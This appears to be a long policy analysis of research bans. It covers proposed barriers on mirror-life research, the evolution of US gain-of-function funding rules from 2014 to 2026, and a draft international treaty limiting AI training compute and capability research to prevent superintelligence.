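The sociologist John Evans, a philosopher, a bioethicist and two synthetic biologists had been discussing mirror molecules for several years when the Science article came out, and both biologists had signed it. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (2025), Evans, Callender and colleagues agreed that nobody should make mirror bacteria but complained that the article gave little guidance on which research leading up to them should remain lawful. Readers might take it to allow everything up to the last easy step, or to forbid any work that could someday help make the bacteria. The five pointed out that all biochemistry produces knowledge that could help.

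Their remedy was a series of barriers. Research above a barrier would be unrestricted and research below it banned. On reaching a barrier, scientists and the public would have to stop and decide whether to keep it. A good barrier, in their view, must be clear enough that nobody crosses it by accident and mark a difference people care about. They criticised a rule that would allow gene editing only for "serious" diseases, because nobody can say where seriousness begins.

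| Barrier | Case for stopping there | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Making an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Halts progress earliest | Gives up useful work in ordinary biology, including protein drugs |
| Making a mirror ribosome | Anyone can tell when it has happened; work on other mirror parts can go on | Gives up a possible source of mirror drugs |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or wall | Without an enclosure there is no cell | Close to the end, when investors may already be pressing to continue |
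| Making a mirror cell that cannot reproduce | Clear to scientists and the public | Few would do the work if they could go no further |
| Making a mirror cell that cannot reproduce outside the laboratory | Prevents simple escapes | Adamala and colleagues think somebody could remove the safeguard |

Evans and colleagues did not formally choose, but they suggested that the mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now. Their argument resembles the "red light" in the atomic plan of 1946, because an inspector who found a mirror ribosome would not need to know what its owner meant to do with it. The first barrier would be as easy to recognise, but drawing the line there would turn a ban on mirror life into a restriction on ordinary biology, the clearest case of upstream extension among the five.

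The group's example of a lasting barrier is the one between editing genes in a patient's body and editing them in an embryo, which would pass the changes on to its descendants. They say this barrier has held for 50 years, and it mostly has, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made gene-edited babies. Most scientists were appalled and a Chinese court sent him to prison, so the norm survived the breach, whereas a single breach of a ban on mirror bacteria might be impossible to undo.

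A RAND physical scientist, replying to the group in Issues in Science and Technology, complained that pauses for deliberation suit researchers who follow rules, but that somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe will ignore them. At present, such a person has no hope of doing the long and expensive groundwork alone. The scientist wanted other researchers to avoid doing it for them, with a "firebreak" around the ban wide enough to keep the goal out of their reach, even if that blocks some beneficial research. Kurzweil had argued that a ban would leave terrorists with a monopoly on dangerous skills, whereas the RAND scientist thought terrorists would never acquire these skills unless open science developed them first. The scientist's view is more convincing than Kurzweil's for mirror life, which needs many kinds of expert and offers little commercial reward. It would be less convincing for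 a field with large profits, where respectable firms would have a reason to move their work abroad.

### A line that would have to move

Adamala and colleagues proposed judging the rules by whether anyone trying to make mirror bacteria would still face several steps that are scientifically hard, expensive and slow. They listed two things to block, a complete mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell, but did not list the ribosome. They also suggested monitoring sales of the chemical units of mirror DNA and RNA, which would give governments a material to track, as they have with plutonium.

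This test implies that the line will move. Suppose that ten hard steps lie between today's chemistry and a mirror bacterium, and that a ban starts at the seventh step to keep the last four out of reach. If better tools make two of those four easy, the ban has to start at the fifth step to restore the margin of four hard steps. If laboratories have already taken the fifth and sixth steps, no ban can restore it. Progress in ordinary biology could therefore tighten the rules on mirror research even if the ban's purpose stayed the same, and the restrictions would reach the earlier steps, which are the most useful for other purposes. Adamala and colleagues asked for regular reviews because they expected science to open new routes.

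Oehm concludes that regulators should not draw a line just short of the final disaster, since a small overstep would then put the world at risk. An earlier line, however, blocks more research and gives regulators more to police. Another proposal under discussion would limit the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell, allowing pieces with a few genes but not those approaching a whole genome. A numerical limit like this is easy to apply and to lower later.

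### Moratoriums and definitions

In July 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee released a draft report recommending a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Two months later the US National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the 2024 warning. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record the views of individual speakers and do not represent a consensus.

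Alta Charo, a retired professor of law and bioethics, told the workshop that UNESCO's moratorium would have no means of enforcement. She also warned against moratoriums with no stated end. In 2015 the organisers of a summit on gene editing had advised scientists not to make heritable changes until there was a "societal consensus", which nobody defined. She considered this a call for prohibition in all but name. The Science article did better on this point, because its authors said they would change their minds if there were compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

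Charo's other lesson was that badly drafted definitions can make a ban too broad. Some early bans on human cloning were meant to prevent cloned babies but also covered pure laboratory work. Some bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s covered embryos, because they counted a fertilised egg as a fetus. These narrow bans spread to research they were not designed for, and they did so from the day they took effect. Defining terms precisely is easy by the standards of arms control, and the workshop spent part of its time trying to separate "mirror biology", the study of mirror-image molecules, from "mirror life".

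Participants disagreed about whether building a mirror-image ribosome should be a red line. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist, thought it might be, because it could offer a route to a system that copies itself. Others pointed out that large technical obstacles might remain after that step, and questioned how easily it would lead to such a system. One member of the planning committee thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund wanted unambiguous technical milestones at which research would pause while people weighed the evidence.

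David Gillum and two colleagues, who organised a separate workshop, made a similar suggestion in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. They would allow low-risk work, restrict work on anything that copies itself, and set "evidence gates" at which a scientific milestone triggers a fresh review. These reviews could loosen the rules as well as tighten them, so the rules would be less likely to keep getting stricter, provided that the reviewers were equally willing to do either.

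### Positions in 2026

In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that progress could enable a wider range of people to attempt it. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told BBC Science Focus that the sensible first step was a global moratorium on research explicitly aimed at making mirror cells. No group is known to be doing such research, so a moratorium would disrupt almost nothing. Fady would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but he could accept one if its makers promised never to put it into a cell.

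Fady's two positions rest on different kinds of rule. A moratorium on explicit aims depends on researchers' stated goals, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on purpose. It allows useful chemistry, but a laboratory could do most of the forbidden work under another description. A rule against making a mirror ribosome applies regardless of intent and is easier to check, but it would block some medicines. Diplomats have also considered acting through the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty bars biological agents that have no peaceful justification, however they are made, so it should already cover a mirror bacterium built as a weapon, though it would not obviously cover one made for research.

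Funders have moved faster than treaty-makers. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have declined to pay for work aimed at mirror life. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, added "mirror biology" to the topics in its guidance on research that people might misuse. The guidance is only a prompt to think about risk, but it covers the whole field, including harmless drug molecules. *Risky Business*, from the American security organisation NTI, goes further and recommends that funders require structured risk assessments in all proposals, to keep research within agreed boundaries. A chemist who wants to make a longer-lasting painkiller might then have to explain why the work poses no catastrophic risk. Most could do so in a page, and the burden would be closer to the chemical industry's declarations than to a prohibition. No one has yet measured whether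 such requirements turn researchers away.

The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group has been preparing recommendations on where to set limits. Its four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a research institute in Shenzhen. Chinese participation matters because a rule against mirror ribosomes that bound only American and European laboratories would not cover Zhu's laboratory in Hangzhou. Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to start with China, share risk assessments openly, and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so.

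## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous: United States policy, 2014 to 2026

In July 2026 the United States government barred federal money for creating mirror organisms. The prohibition is a footnote in a policy on gain-of-function research, or experiments that give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Virologists do some of this work to learn which natural viruses could cause a pandemic and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic.

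The 2026 policy is the fifth set of federal rules on this research since 2014. All five are conditions on government funding, like President Bush's limits on stem cell research, and none is a criminal law. Their purpose has hardly changed, but they now cover a much wider range of work.

### Three viruses

The dispute began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes how researchers then voluntarily stopped work on the virus until early 2013. In 2012 the government also began to review federally funded experiments on 15 dangerous agents and toxins that could have any of seven worrying results, such as making an agent more harmful or more resistant to treatment. The rules no longer list the 15 agents, but they still include the seven results.

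In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make a virus more harmful or better at spreading among mammals through the air. The White House asked scientists with other funding to stop such work voluntarily.

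Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS researchers had argued that they needed a virus able to infect mice in order to test drugs and vaccines. After a closer look, officials decided that almost half of the halted work should continue.

Officials also had to decide which experiments the definition covered. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that suspects a laboratory origin for Covid-19, describes a 2016 example in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The non-profit EcoHealth Alliance reported that its Chinese partners had built hybrid bat coronaviruses, and it proposed to test how well the viruses infected cells. NIH managers referred the plan to an ad hoc committee, which let it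 proceed. These viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes Covid-19, but the episode gave critics a reason to distrust an agency that both pays for research and judges how dangerous it is.

The pause ended in December 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with a review of any proposal likely to create an enhanced germ that could spread uncontrollably among people and cause severe illness or death. The review covered more germs than the pause, which had applied to only three kinds of virus, but it added scrutiny instead of cutting off funding. By early 2023 the department had put only three projects through the review.

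### Wider rules that never got going

Covid-19 made the 2017 definition look too narrow. As Zimmer and Mueller (2023) noted in the New York Times, the coronavirus killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected but still caused a global catastrophe, so a rule written for highly lethal germs could miss the cause of the next one. In January 2023 the government's biosecurity advisory board proposed covering a much broader range of pathogens. Many researchers thought this went too far. The Dispatch, citing the journal Science, reports that they feared it would hamper studies of the common cold and herpesviruses.

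The White House published a compromise policy in May 2024. It sent more studies to special review than before but was narrower than the board's proposal, according to the Science article excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy merged the 2012 and 2017 reviews and replaced the 15 agents with a far longer list. It explicitly excluded some organisms, including the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can usually be treated with antibiotics. Neither side was satisfied, with some researchers calling for an independent agency to decide on risky experiments and others warning against restrictive rules (Zimmer and Mueller 2024).

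Universities had a year to prepare for the new rules, which were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace them.

### The order of May 2025

The order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. These are almost the same as the seven listed in 2012. Broadly, they are making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity to it, making it harder to treat or detect, helping it survive or spread, changing which hosts it infects, making people more susceptible to it, and recreating an extinct one. In 2012 such work needed a review if it involved one of 15 agents, but the 2025 order withdrew funding for it whatever the agent.

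NIH stopped accepting applications for such research within two days. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) ended support for it in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended all other support for it until a new policy was in place. The agency would consider no exceptions. Grant holders had 12 days to review their projects and report any the agency had missed.

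Some institutions prepared to stop projects before officials had ruled on them. The day after the NIH's first notice, its deputy director for intramural research told the agency's own scientists that they could pause a project ahead of an official determination (Schor (2025), in *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research*). University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, a guidance page for staff, calls the order "fairly broad" and warns that scientists had no clear way to show that a project fell outside it. Nobody has counted the experiments that scientists stopped as a precaution, so the published suspensions are a minimum.

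Those suspensions became public in July 2025. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, had sent the White House a letter flagging 172 more awards for possible suspension. Forty organisations protested in a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), and ASM (2025) argued that the suspensions made the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

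Most of the suspended tuberculosis projects used common techniques to identify genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Some were meant to weaken the bacterium. Twelve fell under the outcome that covers resistance to treatment, although drug-resistant tuberculosis is already widespread in nature and the researchers were trying to overcome it. Treatment Action Group wants the funding restored, so it is not neutral, but the awards had all passed peer review and complied with existing safety rules.

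### The argument over the list

The NIH described how it chose the projects in a social media post, which appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. According to the post, the director's office asked the agency's infectious disease institute for projects that "could potentially fall under the definition". The institute's staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they decided did not meet the definition. The NIH called this second step inappropriate, and Memoli ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. According to Treatment Action Group, the Washington Post reported that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe.

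A project meets the order's definition only if it has one of the seven outcomes and could also do significant harm to society. The staff applied both conditions, while Memoli left the second for later. Many tuberculosis experiments arguably meet the first condition, but it is much harder to see how they would start an epidemic. His approach was reasonable for a short pause, since a few weeks' delay does little harm and one overlooked experiment might do a great deal. But it went further than the NIH's June notice, which had announced the suspension of projects "meeting the definition".

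The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write a new policy. They published it in July 2026, more than ten months late, and the projects stayed suspended in the meantime.

Both the broader definition and the way officials applied it probably contributed to the tuberculosis suspensions. The 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus, and the 2024 rules left the tuberculosis bacterium off their list, so without the broader definition probably none of the 22 awards would have been suspended. But NIH reviewers using the same definition had cleared nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies. If those studies are among the 22, Memoli's reading accounts for about half the suspensions, and the staff would have suspended the other half anyway. Haste may have contributed to that half, because the staff had only weeks to decide.

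A few suspensions had almost nothing to do with the definition. Science's news report on the 2026 policy, which the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, mentions suspended projects that did not use pathogens directly but studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses. It is hard to read "research on an infectious agent" as including them.

### The policy of July 2026

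The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, turned the suspension into a standing ban on federal funding. It keeps the seven outcomes but covers more research. The order covered research that "seeks or achieves" an outcome, and the policy adds research with a "substantial risk" of achieving one. The outcome about susceptible people now also includes animals and plants.

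The policy has no list of pathogens and applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause disease in any living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. Read literally, this includes bread mould. A second condition, that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", keeps the ban from covering most of microbiology. The policy's examples are a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Dangerous information can also count.

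The footnote on mirror life adds "creation of mirror organisms" to the first of the seven outcomes. It does not define a mirror organism, and the policy does not mention mirror ribosomes or the mirror molecules that chemists are developing as drugs. Funding for those therefore seems to remain available, although an official could decide that a mirror ribosome is too close to the banned organism. This is close to what the 38 scientists who raised the alarm had asked for. The journal Science reported that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life.

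A separate clause bars federal support for any life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern abroad, whether or not the research could make pathogens more dangerous. "Life-science research" here covers all of biology, including a study of butterflies in China. The government has used a policy about pathogens to pursue its rivalry with other states.

| Rules | What they covered | Effect on covered work | Known reach |
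|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new funding | 21 projects halted, 10 later exempted |
| 2017 framework | Germs likely to spread widely and cause severe disease | Extra review | 3 projects reviewed by early 2023 |
| 2024 policy | A long list of agents, without tuberculosis, and possible pandemic germs | Extra review | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Suspension | More than 40 awards suspended, 172 more flagged |
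| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | Funding ban, with review of doubtful cases | 40 projects still paused |

Most of the expansion of the restrictions in the table came in one step in 2025, when a new administration removed the list of organisms and turned a review into a suspension. Before that, the 2017 framework was milder than the pause it replaced, and the 2024 policy was narrower than the proposal that preceded it.

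### Reviews and penalties

Under the 2026 policy, a scientist applying for federal money must state in writing whether the project is banned or could turn into banned research. The university certifies the application under penalty of law. If the project could turn into banned research, a university committee of at least five experts weighs its risks and benefits. A single national review body, whose members will include police and national security officials as well as biologists, then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency. The body must make sure the project does not meet the definition of banned research, and it cannot approve a project that does, even if the benefits are large.

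Scientists must also keep checking their work after they receive funding. If an experiment may have become banned research, they must stop it and report it within 24 hours. An official can cancel an offender's federal funding and exclude the offender from life-science grants for up to five years. A researcher's violation may also count as a violation by their employer.

The last provision could discourage far more work than the ban itself. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in federal life-science money, and one of its laboratories wants a $500,000 grant for an experiment that the ban might cover. A five-year exclusion would cost the university $1.5 billion. On expected value alone, the university should refuse the grant if it thinks the chance of that penalty is above one in 3,000. Officials would probably not impose the maximum for an honest mistake, but the university could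 not be sure of that.

The policy partly protects against this. A project does not count as doubtful if experts think the dangerous outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. Development of essential medical products may continue, and reviewers can deal with a declared emergency within 30 days. But the exemption for medical products may not help the tuberculosis scientists, most of whom had no product yet and were still looking for targets for future drugs or vaccines.

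### Too loose and too strict

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argues in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that research of this kind "can significantly endanger American lives", and presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer review their own work. That change addresses the complaint about the Wuhan grant and is close to the independent agency that some researchers wanted in 2024.

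The case for a ban is stronger the more likely an accident is, and published estimates of that risk are very far apart. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year's work on a deadly, transmissible flu virus in one high-containment laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, with an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths. Ron Fouchier, whose Dutch laboratory had done one of the 2011 bird flu experiments, replied that its precautions made an outbreak less likely than once in billions of years. The truth probably lies between these estimates, and even a risk far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's would be a lot to accept for one experiment. Both estimates are for a fast-spreading virus, so neither is a reason to stop work on tuberculosis.

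The critics mostly accept that some experiments should not happen. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat illness. In Science he added that broad reporting duties and severe penalties could drive scientists away from valuable work. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, went further, saying she thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. She also objected that scientists have to state in advance what an experiment might do, when they often run experiments because nobody knows.

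Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, has wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, so his doubts carry particular weight. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that the possible ways of carrying out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Both are possible because the policy relies heavily on the judgement of the person filling in the form. A nervous scientist can abandon a harmless project, while a confident one can decide that a risky project would not have significant consequences and tick "no". The review body may audit at most a quarter of these "no" answers each year. A list of organisms would leave scientists with less to decide, but it would miss any germ that nobody had thought to include.

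The policy also has a gap that better wording could not fix, because it governs federal money. A company can still use private funds for work that the policy would stop at a federally funded university. A privately funded flu experiment could therefore be lawful while a publicly funded study of tuberculosis waits for permission. Universities that take federal money must report their privately funded work of this kind each year, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. According to a footnote, ending such research everywhere in the United States would need a new law, and an official working group is to look at the options. Computer-only design of new agents is also exempt, unless it involves a country or person of concern.

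### Since July

From 20 July 2026, the policy gave agencies 90 days (until 18 October) to set up the review body and 120 days (until 17 November) to issue guidance, though another passage gives them 180 days for the guidance. Universities have 180 days (until 16 January 2027) to appoint their committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once the guidance and the review body are in place, and agencies can then process the flagged projects one by one.

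Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, shows no such guidance from the NIH and still lists the policy under future changes. By then the 40 projects had been waiting for about 16 months. About half concern tuberculosis, according to Science's report, and the NIH has suspended at least several more studies since. Researchers cannot easily keep a team together for that long without pay, so some of the projects may never resume, even if the review body clears them.

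The NIH has meanwhile tightened some related rules and loosened others. In August it proposed extending its safety guidelines, which date from the 1970s and cover genetically engineered material, to all biological hazards. The proposal would also ease the burden on some laboratories by removing "red tape for low-risk research", according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). In October the agency revived a network that studies emerging diseases but forbade it to search for new viruses in wild animals, which researchers think defeats the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Finding a virus does not make it more dangerous, so the seven outcomes do not cover this work, but it is an earlier step because an experimenter needs a natural virus to start from. The restriction therefore looks like upstream extension,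 but so far it applies to only one programme.

On 13 November the NIH issued guidance requiring federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. From October 2027, the same requirement will apply to machines that make DNA. Bostrom had suggested something similar in 2019. The rule affects far more laboratories than the gain-of-function ban because so much of biology uses synthetic DNA, but it only requires them to buy from compliant suppliers and keep records. Scientists don't have to predict how an experiment will turn out.

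## Banning superintelligence while leaving other research free

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

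The ban would end once both conditions were met, but it has no set end date. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners requested in 2023. The ban would also be targeted. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, presented AI tools as a way to help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

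The Statement includes no test for superintelligence, no means of enforcement and no way to decide when scientists agree. That last gap resembles the undefined "societal consensus" on gene editing that Alta Charo criticised. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, filled most of these gaps with a draft treaty and a commentary on each article, published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In a version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues presented the draft as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice.

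Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence think that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine share human aims, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They accept that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technologies, but want an exception for this one.

### What the draft would limit

The main limits apply to training, in which a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model to adjust its internal settings. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as multiplying two numbers. It compares hardware with the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 990 trillion of these steps a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

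| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored sites |

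The limits are low by industry standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose this ceiling partly to leave a margin in case methods improve. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 likewise set limits that forced countries to scrap ships they already had.

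The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s working at a realistic pace would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore train modest models without telling anybody, but a banned run would be very slow.

Governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Owners could keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a bigger data centre and use them remotely. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest of the agreement from May 2026, compares 16 H100s to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. The draft's definition also covers every supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather, so the rules would affect far more than AI companies from the first day.

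A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle band would send the code, the data and an estimate of the computation required to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques from an approved list, and the inspectorate could stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

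People could keep using existing models, as long as inspectors could verify that the chips were running them and not training new ones. The inspectorate could grant exemptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considered safe. An exemption could even permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP, but it would depend on the director's judgement, and either the United States or China could veto it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives chemists more certainty, because its permitted purposes are part of the treaty and no official has to grant them.

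### Can anyone define superintelligence?

Some critics of a ban argue that nobody can define superintelligence, so a law against it would either be meaningless or mean whatever officials wanted. The draft does define it, as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is useless as a test, because only the destruction of humanity would prove conclusively that an AI met it.

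Inspectors would never need to apply the definition, however. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by their abilities, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict these before training. They therefore limit computing, which inspectors can measure. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The atomic consultants of 1946 took the same approach when they proposed treating any private uranium mine as a breach, whatever its owner's plans.

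This answers the complaint that the ban would mean nothing, but strengthens the complaint that it is too broad. If nobody knows where the dangerous level lies, a cautious authority has to set the limit far below it, which will ban many harmless models. The paper also acknowledges that its definition of AI may be too broad and should be refined to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. The definition is deliberately wide because a ban on today's machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for another route to superintelligence that the wording did not cover.

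### Why the limits would have to fall

Developers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computing. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a limit is meant to keep a certain ability out of reach, it has to fall at the same rate. After *t* years, a limit that started at *L* would have to be:

*L* / 3^*t*

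The limit of 16 chips would therefore have to drop to one chip when 3^*t* reached 16, after about 2.5 years. After about 4.2 years, 3^*t* would reach 100, and a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22. The 16 unmonitored chips that would take two years to train it today could then finish in a week. To keep the training time at two years, officials would have to cut the chip limit a hundredfold, to 0.16 of an H100. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would be about one ordinary PC.

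This is a pure case of threshold tightening, and the draft anticipates it. The draft states that widespread home computers would eventually become dangerous, that governments might be unable to monitor them, and that it would be wrong to try. It proposes banning the research behind the progress that drives the limit down.

How long this would help depends on how much progress the ban prevented. The table uses the same formula with slower rates, invented for illustration.

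| Yearly fall in the computing needed | 16 chips must become 1 after | 10^24 FLOP becomes 10^22 after |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold (the estimated trend) | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6.8 years | 11.4 years |
| 1.1-fold | 29 years | 48 years |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. A research ban that only halved the rate of progress would not be enough, because even the slowest rate in the table would bring the limit down to one chip within 30 years. Either the research ban has to be nearly complete, or officials will have to tighten the thresholds anyway.

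The longer an agreement takes to start, the worse this problem gets. If training has kept getting more efficient at the same rate since August 2025, when the limits were being chosen, a run at the 10^24 limit would now produce a model that would have needed about four times as much computing then. DeepSeek's R1, a model close to the frontier in early 2025, took about that much. The proposal accounts for this by letting negotiators change the figures.

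Two other risks support the case for a research ban. The first is a sudden jump in progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and officials would have little warning of another such jump. The second is that researchers might succeed with a completely different approach that needs few chips, in which case limits on chips would prevent very little.

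### The research that would stop

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

1. training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
2. ways of spreading training across many unmonitored places;
3. advances in manufacturing chips for AI;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Part of the inspectorate would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prevent, and could move the boundary between the two. Countries could not fund, host, publish or even teach the forbidden work. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

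The ban forbids research several steps before anybody has a superintelligent machine. This lets the authority leave owners of small numbers of chips alone, instead of allowing the research and regulating ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues chose the ban because it affects fewer people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics.

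To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. The penalties might be severe, as a footnote suggests that governments consider whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence should be a crime against humanity. Such penalties could deter a lot of lawful work, especially since the line between forbidden and permitted research depends on phrases such as "significantly increase model capabilities", which experts could interpret differently.

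The draft contains two partial remedies. Researchers could ask the inspectorate where the boundary lies, whereas scientists affected by the 2025 order on pathogens had no clear way to find out. Scher and colleagues also cite the International Science and Technology Center, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs after 1994. Paying AI researchers to do other work would be cheaper than catching them doing banned research, and it would help other fields if the researchers moved into them.

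The restrictions on chips would probably have the largest effects outside AI. Scher and colleagues expect little spillover from monitoring the factories, because inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip. But factories make both with some of the same processes, and printing smaller circuits improves both. A ban on advances in manufacturing AI chips could therefore hold back phones, cars and laboratory instruments. Electrical devices are near the middle of the network that Acemoglu and colleagues mapped, so a ban there could do more harm than one at the edge.

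The authors also foresee restricting research on home computers if these became good at training AI.

### What other sciences would lose

Scher and colleagues hope that the ban on research can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". The hope is reasonable for specialised systems. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, needed less than 10^22 FLOP by outside estimates, so a laboratory could train something similar without permission. Larger scientific models, such as successors to ESM3, would each need an exemption. EvolutionaryScale used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the ceiling, to train ESM3, which designs proteins.

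Even a model in the middle band would be delayed if its makers had invented a new technique, because they could use only methods from the approved list. Good scientific models often include new methods, so this rule would affect the biologists and physicists whom the draft tries to protect. The inspectorate could also slow the links between chips to prevent large-scale training, but large simulations of weather or molecules need fast links too.

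Much of AI's value to science now comes from general-purpose models, which makes it harder to ban superintelligence while leaving other research free. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with two systems specialised in mathematics. A year later both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold with general-purpose language models. In 2026 such models have solved problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

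An exemption for "scientific discovery" would not cover the next generation of these models. To find a long proof, a model has to plan, test ideas, write code and detect its own mistakes, and a model that does this well can also help build better AI. The draft forbids improvements in general ability, whatever people use it for. Mathematicians would therefore lose future progress in one of their most productive tools, even though proving theorems is not considered dangerous.

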